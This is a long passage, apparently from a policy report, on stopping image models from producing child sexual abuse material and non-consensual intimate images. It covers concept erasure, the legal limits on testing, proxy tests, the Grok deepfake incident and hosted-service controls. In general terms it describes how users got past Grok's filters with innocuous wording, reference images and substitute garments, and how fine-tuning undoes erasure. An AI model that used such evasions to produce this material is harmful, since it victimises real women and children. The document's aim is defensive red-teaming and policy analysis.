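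Removing one concept from a model can also damage others that have little in common with it. When Gandikota and colleagues erased French horns from a model, a classifier's accuracy on the model's pictures of nine other kinds of object fell from 76% to 49%. Children and adults share nearly all their visual features, and no visible feature distinguishes a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. An edit that reliably removed teenagers would therefore probably damage the model's pictures of young adults too.

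CoGFD, one of the twelve methods on the leaderboard, was designed to erase combinations of concepts. It was tested there on nudity alone, and failed on 16% of ordinary prompts and half of those in one adversarial set. These results are weak evidence of how well it blocks combinations, but they give no reason to rely on it to prevent CSAM.

Fine-tuning makes the task even harder. A self-destructing model would have to keep working after training on either ordinary pictures of children or adult sexual content, but fail after training on both. Kale and colleagues describe this problem as largely unexplored.

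The law rules out the most direct ways of training such a defence. ESD makes the model generate partly denoised images of the concept it is erasing, so using it directly on CSAM would mean steering the model towards illegal images a thousand times. SalUn and GIFT need examples of the harmful images, which developers generally cannot legally hold or train on. These restrictions don't apply to lawful images of adult nudity, which helps explain why the benchmarks concentrate on it.

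A closed-form edit needs only words, so a developer could apply one to the combination without making or holding any abuse images. But UCE, one such edit, left nudity in a third of the pictures in Komaei Koma and colleagues' test, and the developer couldn't lawfully generate CSAM to check whether the edit had worked.

Hotlines can help with part of this. According to Kale and colleagues, hotlines are allowed to train models on the abuse images they hold, so a hotline could in principle run training like GIFT's for a developer, but only law enforcement could generate images to check the result. The researchers recommend that companies set up secure partnerships with hotlines and law enforcement, and that other researchers look for defences that need no harmful material. Until such defences exist, a developer's most practical option is to erase nudity from the model altogether.

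## Testing a model when the test material is illegal

After filtering a model's training data or erasing nudity from the finished model, a developer still has to find out whether the model can produce CSAM. Testing this directly, by requesting CSAM many times and counting how often the model produces it, is a crime in most countries because it creates new abuse images. But a developer who skips the test could release a model that produces such images for anyone who asks.

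### Who may handle the material

Kale and colleagues set out what different groups may do, mainly under US law:

| Activity | General public | AI developers | Hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

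The restriction in the last row prevents the people who build the models from testing them directly. Governments give some people security clearance to read secret documents, but no clearance allows a company's engineer to run this test.

In the US, the constitutional right to free speech protects some AI-generated CSAM, though not faked pornography of teenage girls, according to *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024). A separate federal law bans obscene computer-generated images of minors even when no real child exists, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* A tester can't safely rely on the narrow free speech protection, because nobody knows before a picture is generated whether it will be obscene or resemble a real child. British law bans indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children as well as photographs. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would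 Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines this difference between the two countries.

### Testing the two concepts separately

CSAM combines a child with sexual content, and a developer can test for each separately. Testers ask the model for ordinary pictures of children and, in separate runs, for pictures of nude adults. If the model can't produce one of the two, it can't combine them, at least in response to the kinds of prompt tested. If it can produce both, the developer should assume that it can combine them into CSAM through concept fusion. Thorn would then advise the developer to retrain or edit the model, or to keep it on a hosted service.

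This rule is cautious, since it also restricts any model that can depict both concepts but rarely combines them. Testing each concept separately can't measure how often a model combines them, because multiplying the two success rates doesn't give the rate for the combination. In Kale and colleagues' portrait experiments, that rate varied widely with the training data and sampling method. Separate tests can therefore justify a decision about release, but they can't provide a value for Q.

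A test for adult nudity can also accidentally produce CSAM if the person looks 16. Testers can lower this risk by requesting only clearly middle-aged people and having software screen the results before anyone sees them. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), an industry group's guide to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), advises companies to decide beforehand how they will handle and report illegal results. The group has also written a standard template for reporting such images to NCMEC, the US hotline. The template includes a statement that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which should spare investigators some of the effort they wasted on Amazon's reports.

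### What a child wearing glasses can stand for

A proxy concept is a harmless concept that testers use in place of an illegal one. According to Kale and colleagues, US developers report either testing proxies or avoiding such tests altogether. The proxy Kale and colleagues used, a blonde person wearing glasses, tests only whether a model can combine two things it learned separately. Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses, which is closer to the real problem because the test also depends on how well the model depicts children.

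Their result is strong evidence about one defence, filtering the training data. If a model trained on filtered data can still produce a child wearing glasses, the filter has failed to remove the concept of a child. The test doesn't show whether the model can also produce CSAM, because that depends on what the model has learned about sexual content.

The proxy may also show roughly how much a filter helps. Let P(C) be the chance that a picture shows a child, and P(G|C) the chance that the child wears glasses. The success rate for the proxy is

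r_G = P(C) × P(G|C)

For sexual content, S, it is

r_S = P(C) × P(S|C)

Filtering out children reduces P(C). If it leaves P(G|C) and P(S|C) unchanged, r_G and r_S fall by the same proportion. In an invented example, a filter cuts r_G from 80% to 20%, which raises Q for the proxy from 2 to 14. If r_S started at 4%, the same fourfold cut would reduce it to 1% and raise Q from 74 to 299. The proxy would correctly measure the filter's proportional benefit, but its Q would be far too low for the illegal images.

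Even the proportion may not carry over. A model that learned sexual content only from pictures of adults may be more likely to depict an adult when a prompt is sexual, so P(C) could differ between the two tests. Glasses are also a small addition to a face, while sexual conduct involves whole bodies and poses, which may be harder to combine with a child. But a model trained on a lot of pornography may have learned to depict sexual content better than glasses, and its training data may also contain abuse images that hash matching missed. Nobody can tell from the proxy alone which of these effects is larger.

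A proxy is least useful for testing protections that recognise abuse. A safety filter that blocks sexual images of children should not block an image of a child wearing glasses, so the model could generate the proxy image even if the filter were perfect. Developers can test a prompt filter with the image generator disconnected, so that a prompt the filter misses produces no image. But Kale and colleagues warn that prompts written by testers may not resemble those of real offenders, and recommend that companies use trusted organisations to share the prompts they encounter.

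A direct test of the proxy would measure Q for both glasses and CSAM on several models and check whether the two values rise and fall together. Under the rules in the table, only law enforcement could do this. Researchers could lawfully do part of the work with adults, for example by filtering elderly people out of a dataset and comparing how far the filter reduces pictures of elderly people wearing glasses and pictures of nude elderly people. This would test whether glasses are a fair substitute for nudity, but not whether the result also applies to children.

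### Stopping before an image exists

Kale and colleagues suggest auditing a diffusion model before it finishes removing the noise. Software would compare the model's partial results or internal signals with patterns associated with a concept, then stop the generation. Nobody would see an abuse image, which would protect testers and reduce the legal risk.

Stopping image generation early might not remove the legal risk. Kale and colleagues state that directly prompting for CSAM is illegal in the United States, so stopping early doesn't help if the request is itself the offence. The legal status of the partial result is also uncertain, because running the remaining steps would turn it into a picture. Under new British rules on deleting intimate images, a photograph includes "data stored by any means which is capable of conversion into a photograph". Those rules don't cover testing, but they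 are a reason for developers not to assume that an unfinished image is lawful.

An auditor who inspects a model's weights doesn't have to prompt it for CSAM. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a model produce its behaviour, try to find which groups of connections give a model a particular ability. An auditor could then look for connections that combine children with sexual content. Kale and colleagues describe this use as unexplored. To check that the method works, researchers would need models known to produce CSAM, and looking for them could expose the researchers to legal risk. For now, developers can practise on lawful combinations, but they can't certify a model by inspecting its weights.

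### Help from hotlines and police

Hotlines can help developers test the software that detects abuse images in a model's outputs. A developer could give the software to a hotline, which could run it on real abuse images and return only the error rates.

Police, unlike hotlines, could also run the generator on their own premises, using automated tests that the developer supplies, and return only the counts. This would be the most direct evidence available, but showing that Q is very high takes a great many attempts, and the police would have to repeat the test after major changes to the model. Kale and colleagues therefore want policymakers to let vetted institutions run secure tests. They acknowledge that this would need careful rules against misuse, leaks and unnecessary exposure to the images.

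### The United Kingdom's testing defence

The UK has gone furthest towards such a scheme. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025) explained that testers there risked committing an offence if they created criminal images inadvertently. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now gives ministers the power to create a legal defence for people they authorise to test technology. The testing must have one of two purposes:

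- investigating whether someone may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material;
- finding out whether the technology can be used to create it.

The first purpose suits a suspicious model found online, and the second suits a developer's own product before release. An earlier version of the bill covered only tools for generating child abuse images. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies also could not test for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. The final Act therefore covers offences such as creating a fake intimate image of an adult in England and Wales.

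Ministers may charge fees for an authorisation, attach conditions to it, and suspend or withdraw it. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations that create the defence, but not the choice of each tester. The government wants to be able to authorise testers quickly as the technology changes. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. If authorised, a British hotline could do what Kale and colleagues' table reserves for law enforcement.

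The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but the defence depends on the regulations. By early December, the government did not appear to have published any regulations, list of authorised testers or test results, so the change has produced no evidence yet about whether models are safer.

These sections of the Act permit testing but don't require it, so a company that doesn't want to know the result doesn't have to apply. The defence covers only offences under UK law. An American company that ran the same test in the United States, or brought the resulting images back there, would still risk prosecution under US law.

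### Proposals in the United States

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to create a safe harbor (legal protection for people who follow set rules) for companies that test their models for CSAM. In *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published by Tech Policy Press, she argues that the law should encourage the major companies to make their models as safe as possible because tens of millions of people use them every day. According to Newser's summary of her opinion article, she compares testers to security researchers, whom the Justice Department protected in 2022 only after major Russian hacks.

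The comparison supports acting before the next disaster, but testing for CSAM is more dangerous than most security research. A researcher can break into a test computer without hurting anybody, whereas a successful CSAM test creates an illegal image, possibly one that resembles a real child. Someone seeking such images could also pretend to be a tester. These risks are a good reason to authorise testers in advance, as the UK plans to, instead of judging their good faith afterwards.

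Other US proposals protect different people:

- *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes protection for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Companies can close such researchers' accounts or sue them for breaking the terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. A company could promise not to sue, but it can't exempt anyone from criminal law.
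- congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) summarises a bill that would limit the civil liability of developers who follow a voluntary federal framework for finding and reporting CSAM in training data. It would help with cleaning data, not with testing the finished model.
- BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes a bill to protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, provided they meet security requirements. It passed its first chamber in May 2026. It doesn't cover AI testing, but it is a useful model for testers because it protects named companies doing a defined job under contract.

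Only Pfefferkorn's proposal would solve the testing problem, and it isn't yet a bill. Congress may also make companies more responsible for what their models produce. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would require companies to assess a chatbot's risks before offering it to children and ban them from knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that depicts CSAM. If it passed without protection for testers, companies would have to guard against images they can't lawfully test for.

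Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change, but doubts that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer. Much of the abuse on Grok involved adults, and a company can usually test for that without generating CSAM, so the law is not the only obstacle. A safe harbor helps companies that want to test, but the others need a legal duty to test.

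### Testing for intimate images of adults

For adults, a developer can test for the harm directly, without a proxy, if the person in the photograph agrees. An editing model processes a volunteer's picture the same way as a stranger's, so if it can undress a consenting volunteer in a photograph, it could do the same to someone who never consented.

Before consenting, volunteers should know what the model may generate, who will see the results and when the company will delete them. They should also be able to withdraw. Recruiting junior employees is a bad idea because they may find it hard to refuse. All volunteers should be clearly adult but otherwise vary in age, skin colour, build and dress, since a safeguard may work better for some women than others. Running 300 attempts on each of ten volunteers' photographs gives detailed results for only ten people, so testers shouldn't count the 3,000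 attempts as independent cases.

Synthetic faces make larger tests possible, because a developer can generate thousands of photographs of people who don't exist instead of asking real people to let software undress them in their photographs. But some of these faces may look under 18 or resemble a real person. A model may also edit a generated portrait more or less easily than a blurry phone picture, and synthetic faces can't test a safeguard that recognises celebrities. A sensible approach is to run the same small test on photographs of volunteers and on synthetic faces, and use synthetic faces for the larger test only if the results are similar.

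The test also has to match the developer's rule, which may cover changes of outfit and pose as well as nudity. The Tech Coalition recommends that tests include multi-step interactions and several languages.

Testers need to record the number of attempts as well as the number of harmful results. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful results in 1,000 attempts is very different from 500 in 10 million. If the attempts were independent, Q would be 5 in the first case and about 60,000 in the second. Expert testers who improvise can discover new weaknesses, but their success rate doesn't represent ordinary misuse, so automated tests with a fixed method are better for estimating Q.

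Survivors can tell developers things they would otherwise miss, such as which seemingly mild images cause serious harm, or how a former partner uses private knowledge to make a fake convincing. Kale and colleagues recommend consulting survivors of child sexual abuse about how incomplete data cleaning could revictimise them. Developers can learn from survivors without asking them to look at test results or supply their own photographs.

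### Protecting the testers

Like the people who review suspected abuse images in training data, AI testers risk trauma from what they see. The work may also distress them because it involves thinking like an offender and trying to get the model to produce abusive content.

Proxy tests avoid most of this harm. Creţu and colleagues could use members of the public as raters because the pictures were harmless, but a test using CSAM would have to rely on software and a few trained specialists. The software can generate the attempts and sort the results, and existing review tools blur pictures so that people see less detail.

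Software can't completely replace human ingenuity in testing because, as Kale and colleagues note, image models are vulnerable to unusual prompts and offenders quickly find new ones. A company can have people design the attacks and software check the pictures, with trained staff looking only at doubtful cases. It is uncertain whether blurring and similar measures protect testers' health. Finding out would require studies inside companies and their contractors, which may have little incentive to take part.

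Contractors need the same care as employees. Pixel Envy says the industry often outsources red teaming to workers in developing countries, where a company may find it easier to overlook their health. In the UK, ministers could make psychological support and limits on exposure a condition of authorisation.

### Testing open models after fine-tuning

Testing an open-weight model as released shows only how people could misuse it without modifying it. Fine-tuning can undo both data filtering and concept erasure, so a model that passes every test at release can fail within an hour of being downloaded.

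Before releasing the model, the developer should attack it as a misuser would. Testers first remove any separate safety filters, since users can do the same. They then fine-tune copies of the model with several methods, including LoRA, and with increasing numbers of pictures and training steps. After each stage they measure Q again. They record the least effort that restores the ability, which is t₁ in the security game. A defence that holds for 100 steps but fails at 1,000 may delay a misuser by only a few minutes.

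Testers should keep children and sexual content separate here as well. They can fine-tune one copy on ordinary pictures of children and test it with glasses, and fine-tune another on lawful adult nudity and test it only with adults. Training one copy on both would be the most realistic attack, but it could create a model that produces CSAM. British testers have another reason to avoid this, because section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act creates an offence of making or adapting something to create child abuse images, or possessing something made for that purpose. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence had not come into force by July 2026, and the testing defence could cover it.

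Other developers can fine-tune a model on two harmless concepts together to see whether a defence blocks the combination. As with any proxy, the result may not carry over to the illegal material, so success wouldn't prove that the weights are safe to release.

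## Controls in a hosted image generator

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can also put checks around the model. Suppose the student in the opening example uploads his classmate's photograph to a general-purpose hosted editor and asks it to undress her. The service can check his account, his prompt, the photograph and the finished picture, and record what he did.

### One request, step by step

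The student first has to log in, which gives the company an account it can limit or suspend. Kamachee and colleagues recount that when OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in 2022, it required users to verify an email address and state what they intended to do. Registration turns away some casual visitors and reduces users' anonymity, and it isn't working if suspended people keep coming back under new names. An age check can keep children out of adult features, but it doesn't help the classmate, because the student may well be an adult.

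Software then examines the prompt. A list of forbidden words is easy to run and stops people who ask plainly, but it also blocks harmless requests, such as one for a breast cancer leaflet. OpenAI's list also included celebrities' names. Prompt checks fail when users disguise what they want. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation of Grok under Canadian privacy law, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), reports that xAI used filters to detect words such as "child", and that users got around its safeguards with innocuous-looking terms. Sometimes the text of the prompt contains nothing suspicious. In 28% of the Grok cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user asked for a specific costume, typically by attaching a second picture that showed it.

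Checking the uploaded photograph can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from the prompt. Hash matching catches known abuse images, and classifiers estimate whether the picture shows a real person and how old that person is. Age estimates are unreliable around 18, so a cautious service has to refuse sexual edits of many young adults too. Someone has to review a sample of the photographs that passed to find those the checks missed. To enforce a rule against making a real person look more sexual, the service also has to keep the first upload and compare every later edit with it.

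Next, a developer can put a language model in front of the diffusion model and train the language model to refuse harmful requests. A plain diffusion model can't refuse, since it turns any prompt into some picture. This control catches requests that contain no forbidden word. It also refuses some innocent users, and its answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a typical sign of failure is a run of refusals followed by a generated image.

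The last check before delivery examines the finished picture, so clever wording in the prompt no longer matters. Fontana and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how often such a check would block harmless material. They had a large open model, Qwen3.5, examine 50,041 conversations, including the images. It flagged 2,643, of which a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 as abusive. A service that blocked everything the model flagged would have stopped about three harmless conversations for every four abusive ones. That is still only 2.3% of the harmless conversations, but running a large model on every image is expensive. The check also gives no alert for the images it misses, so the company has to look for them.

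Finally, the service may embed an invisible watermark and log the request. Neither prevents the image from being made, but the company can use a log to identify repeat offenders. Logging also means the company stores intimate pictures that somebody could steal. Records only help if the company can analyse them. When the Canadian regulator asked how many harmful images Grok's separate app and website had produced, xAI said it had no reliable way to work this out.

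If the checks failed independently, a chain of them would be very strong. Three checks that each missed 10% of abusive requests would together let through

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. In practice, a request that looks innocent to the word filter often looks innocent to the language model too. If the same tenth of requests defeats all three checks, the chain is no better than one check. Developers therefore gain most from checks that examine different things, such as the words and the finished picture. Errors on harmless requests add up instead: three independent checks that each wrongly blocked 1% would together block almost 3%.

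### How the Grok incident began

People can tag the @Grok account in a public thread on X and get a public reply, or use Grok privately within X or through its own app and website. According to the Canadian investigation, xAI added image generation to the public account in March 2025 and image editing about a month later. In July it introduced the Grok Imagine model, which better preserved the faces in uploaded photographs. The main capabilities later used for abuse were therefore available for months beforehand.

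On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website to edit the picture. It probably wasn't the only cause of the abuse that followed. *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, Dupré's timeline of the affair, cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day that found users succeeding increasingly often from 20 December. Most of the abuse that drew complaints also went through Grok's public account, not the website.

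Publicity may have mattered as much as the button. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the surge in interest to 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day, a fourteenfold increase.

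Before Grok, a person making a sexualised image of someone had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private and post it. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok's public account on X combined these steps. The photograph was often already on X, and generating the picture also published it. One woman who found a sexualised image of herself replied, "I didn't give you my permission".

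### Which controls were missing

xAI did have safeguards. It told the Canadian regulator that it filtered prompts and outputs, matched images against lists of known abuse material and banned pornographic depictions of real people. What was missing was a check of whether these safeguards suited the product. X had assessed the privacy risks of the older image model but did not update that assessment for Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI assessed Grok in general but not the public account, on the grounds that the account only gave people another way to use existing features. That reasoning overlooked the difference between making a picture privately and posting it under the victim's own photograph.

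xAI had considered that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk, partly because it limited how much people could do without logging in. It did not plan for large numbers of logged-in users doing this at once. The companies also had no process for checking whether the people pictured had consented, and maintained that users bore primary responsibility for what they made.

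### How many images there were

Several outside groups estimated the volume, but they did not count the same things:

- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), from a European nonprofit, used software to classify more than 20,000 images.
- Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported an estimate by the AI detection company Copyleaks, which watched part of the stream of images and called its figure conservative.
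- Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes.
- Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to find sexual content. They checked a selection by hand and applied the resulting share to all 4.4 million images.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up to a total of 4.6 million.

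The hourly rates for the last two rows below are the totals divided by the hours covered.

| Source of the estimate | Period | What counted | Result | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images | – |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images | About one a minute | About 60 |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour | About 6,700 |
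| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | About 3 million | About 11,400 |

The last three estimates are fairly close, considering their different definitions. Copyleaks' figure is far lower, probably because it covered only part of the stream on the day the surge began. Indicator gives Oh's result as 6,700 images in 24 hours instead of 6,700 an hour, which would be incompatible with the other large counts. Some reports mention a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in one hour, which is plausible given Oh's average, but a single hour's count shouldn't be multiplied into a daily total.

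TechSpot puts the combined output of the other leading websites for such images at 79 an hour, so Grok was producing about 85 times as many.

None of these estimates shows how many images were non-consensual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so its estimate of three million could include images of invented people, users' own pictures and photographs that were already sexualised. The safest conclusion is that Grok published well over a million sexualised images in under two weeks, and that an unknown but probably large share showed real women who had not consented.

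The estimate for children is based on far fewer images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Chance variation alone makes anything from 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. Its reviewers counted only people who were clearly under 18, so they may have left out many older teenagers. AI Forensics reported that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this figure includes 18-year-olds and isn't limited to sexualised images.

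Few of these pictures led to an official complaint. The eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety raises concerns about misuse of Grok to generate sexualised content* describes reports in Australia rising from almost none to "several" over a couple of weeks. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. A company that measured the problem by reports would have missed nearly all of it.

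### The restrictions and what retests found

X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. Their main technical measures came more than ten days later:

- On 8 January, xAI limited image generation through the public account to paying subscribers. It told the Canadian regulator that it also began blocking requests for sexualised deepfakes there that day.
- On 14 January, X announced that the public account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images elsewhere on its services in places where they are illegal.
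- By June, xAI had stopped free users from generating images and videos in the main image section of its app and website. It said it had also improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that, on X, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 to 14 January. X was only then announcing its wider ban, so the first measures, on 8 January, probably caused much of the drop. A paywall reduces the number of users and links each remaining user to a payment, but it also lets a company earn money from people who misuse the feature.

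The companies told the Canadian regulator that they had extended their blocks to the app and website on 14 January. But AI Forensics reported on 20 January that people could still use both to make images far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity and sexual acts, and Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that both still produced sexual content. The extension either had not taken full effect or did not work. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images made with Grok Imagine of people it suspected were minors.

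Users on X seem to have adapted to the new rule. Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Fontana and colleagues' later data fit this pattern. Only 5% of the successful requests they confirmed asked for swimwear, while 15% asked for a different or more transparent material and 10% for enlarged body parts. These figures cover only successful requests, so a block aimed at bikinis would lower the share for swimwear.

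Their study is the best independent measurement after the restrictions. Between 19 February and 27 March, about 3% of the public conversations in which Grok made an image contained intimate imagery of a real person, made at the user's request. The share was above 4% on several days and once exceeded 6%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the researchers checked only 100 of the conversations that their detector had passed as harmless, and even one miss in a sample that small could mean hundreds across the whole dataset.

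Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't say how far abuse fell. The broader definitions used in the earlier estimates are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 41% or more of images in early January and 3% of conversations in March. The restrictions on X probably prevented a great deal of abuse but left a steady amount that a paywall and a list of garments couldn't stop.

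The companies' own evidence is weaker. X told the Canadian regulator in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but didn't say how many there had been. In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the companies had still not shown that their safeguards worked. The companies refused to suspend Grok Imagine in the meantime, but agreed to annual independent audits.

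That same month, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the pages Wired had found. Because Wired was looking for surviving examples, its search shows that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

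xAI sued a man for making sexualised images of adults and children with Grok, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). Two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, according to *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026).

### Comparing hosted services

Researchers could test whether other companies' controls work better by submitting the same volunteers' photographs and the same requests to each service, repeating every request many times, and comparing the values of Q. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. The closest is AI Forensics' comparison of Grok on X with Grok's app and website, which shows how much results can vary within a single company.

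DALL-E 2 has no known record of large-scale intimate image abuse, and OpenAI kept updating its safeguards as problems appeared. But Kamachee and colleagues cite researchers who got some sexual content past them. DALL-E 2 was also a weaker model on a service with no social network, so the same controls might have been less effective on X.

### Design or faster moderation

Whether a filter counts as safety by design depends more on when the company tests it and what happens if it fails than on where the code sits. A filter is part of the design if testers have attacked it before launch and its failure would delay the launch, but it is a repair if the company adds it after two weeks of abuse. Most of Grok's restrictions in January were repairs, although they stopped images before publication. The Canadian regulator concluded that robust safeguards from the start could likely have prevented the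 harm at a comparable cost.

Some of the most promising measures change how the product works instead of filtering requests. X could have limited the edit button to the user's own pictures, or sent edited pictures privately instead of posting them in the thread. Neither measure depends on recognising a sexual request, so disguised wording wouldn't defeat it. A determined person could still save a photograph, upload it and post the result, but both measures would have removed much of the ease and publicity that made the abuse spread.

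These choices may also cost a company more than a filter does. X's head of product announced record engagement in early January, though he didn't mention the images. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that traffic may be lawful, but a company that depends on it has a financial reason to prefer narrow restrictions to broad ones.

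### Generators that understand more

Many newer image generators are built on multimodal language models, which handle text and pictures in one system. These generators follow long or indirect instructions better than the diffusion models described earlier. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them more dangerous. The study used 1,184 prompts designed to elicit sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe pictures, and generated ten images per prompt with each of two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and five multimodal models.

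The multimodal models generally produced more unsafe images. On a set of long, detailed prompts, the two diffusion models averaged 28% and 20% unsafe images, while the multimodal models ranged from 30% to 61%. When the researchers translated these prompts into Chinese, the diffusion models produced no unsafe images, but one multimodal model, Janus, averaged 18%.

Much of the difference came from failures of the diffusion models. Given 50 prompts from an online forum, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled or meaningless pictures 80% of the time, and it did almost as badly on harmless rewrites of the same prompts. The safety classifier labeled nearly all the garbled pictures safe. Developers can therefore mistake a model's failure to produce usable pictures for safety, and lose that accidental protection when they upgrade the model.

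Leng and colleagues switched off all external filters and used openly available models, so these percentages don't describe any hosted service. They also tested text prompts, not edits of real people's photographs. Even so, a word filter that was adequate for an older generator will miss requests that a newer generator can interpret, especially in other languages. The check has to interpret requests at least as well as the generator does. A model that can interpret an indirect request can also learn to refuse it, but only if its developer trains it to.

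### Protecting the photographs themselves

Image immunisation tries to protect people before anyone uploads their picture. Software changes a photograph so slightly that people don't notice, but an editing model misreads it. Many image models first compress a photograph into a list of numbers with a network called an encoder, E. One kind of immunisation looks for a small change δ to the photograph x that makes its numbers resemble those of an unrelated picture t, such as a plain grey square:

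minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε keeps each pixel close to its original value. When the treatment works, the model edits something more like the grey square than the person, and the result looks wrong.

The protection depends on tiny changes to pixel values, so simple image processing can defeat it. Websites routinely resize and compress posted pictures, so a photograph may lose its protection without anybody attacking it. The software also has to calculate δ for particular models. A δ that disrupts one encoder may not work on another, and the makers of closed services don't publish their encoders.

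A woman also has to choose her protection when she posts the photograph and can't update the copies that other people have saved, so somebody who fails to edit one today can try again with next year's model. Immunisation does nothing for photographs she posted years ago or for those her friends take. It may frustrate a casual misuser who uses one particular tool, but a hosted service shouldn't count it among its controls, and nobody should tell potential victims that it makes their pictures safe to post.

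### Watermarks and provenance data

A service can attach provenance data to a picture, a digitally signed statement that its model made or edited the file. Anybody can check the signature, but a screenshot doesn't include the statement, and many websites strip such data from uploads. A service can also add an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that survives some copying and editing. A picture with neither may still be AI-generated, because someone misusing AI can remove both or use a tool that adds neither.

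When a mark survives, it can lead investigators to the service that made the picture, and the service's log may then lead them to an account. It also lets a company recognise its own outputs when someone uploads them elsewhere. Hotlines need to be more careful, because a mark on an abuse image shows that a model was involved but doesn't rule out that a child needs help. The user may have started with a photograph of a real child.

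Marking generated images is becoming more important because software is getting worse at recognising unmarked ones. Leng and colleagues tested four detectors, two of them commercial, on images made from harmless prompts, and found that images from multimodal models were harder to identify as fake than those from diffusion models. Retraining a detector on images from one multimodal model helped little with images from others, and longer prompts could make images harder to detect even after retraining.

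But a mark doesn't prevent abuse. An account named Grok posted the images on X, usually in reply to the request that had produced them. Viewers could tell that the images were fake, who had asked for them and which company's model had made them, yet people still requested millions of them.

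## Designing chatbots for children and for women facing abuse

The controls in a hosted image generator mostly check one request at a time, but a chatbot can harm a lonely teenager over weeks of conversation in which no single message breaks a rule. The right answer also depends on who is asking. A reply that suits an adult may be dangerous for a 13-year-old, and ordinary advice about passwords may be dangerous for a woman whose partner reads her phone. Developers therefore must plan for the user's situation as well as for forbidden content.

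### Harms to young users

Nearly one in five teenagers and young adults in the United States use AI for mental health advice, according to a finding cited in *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots answer adolescents. General-purpose chatbots were not made to give such advice.

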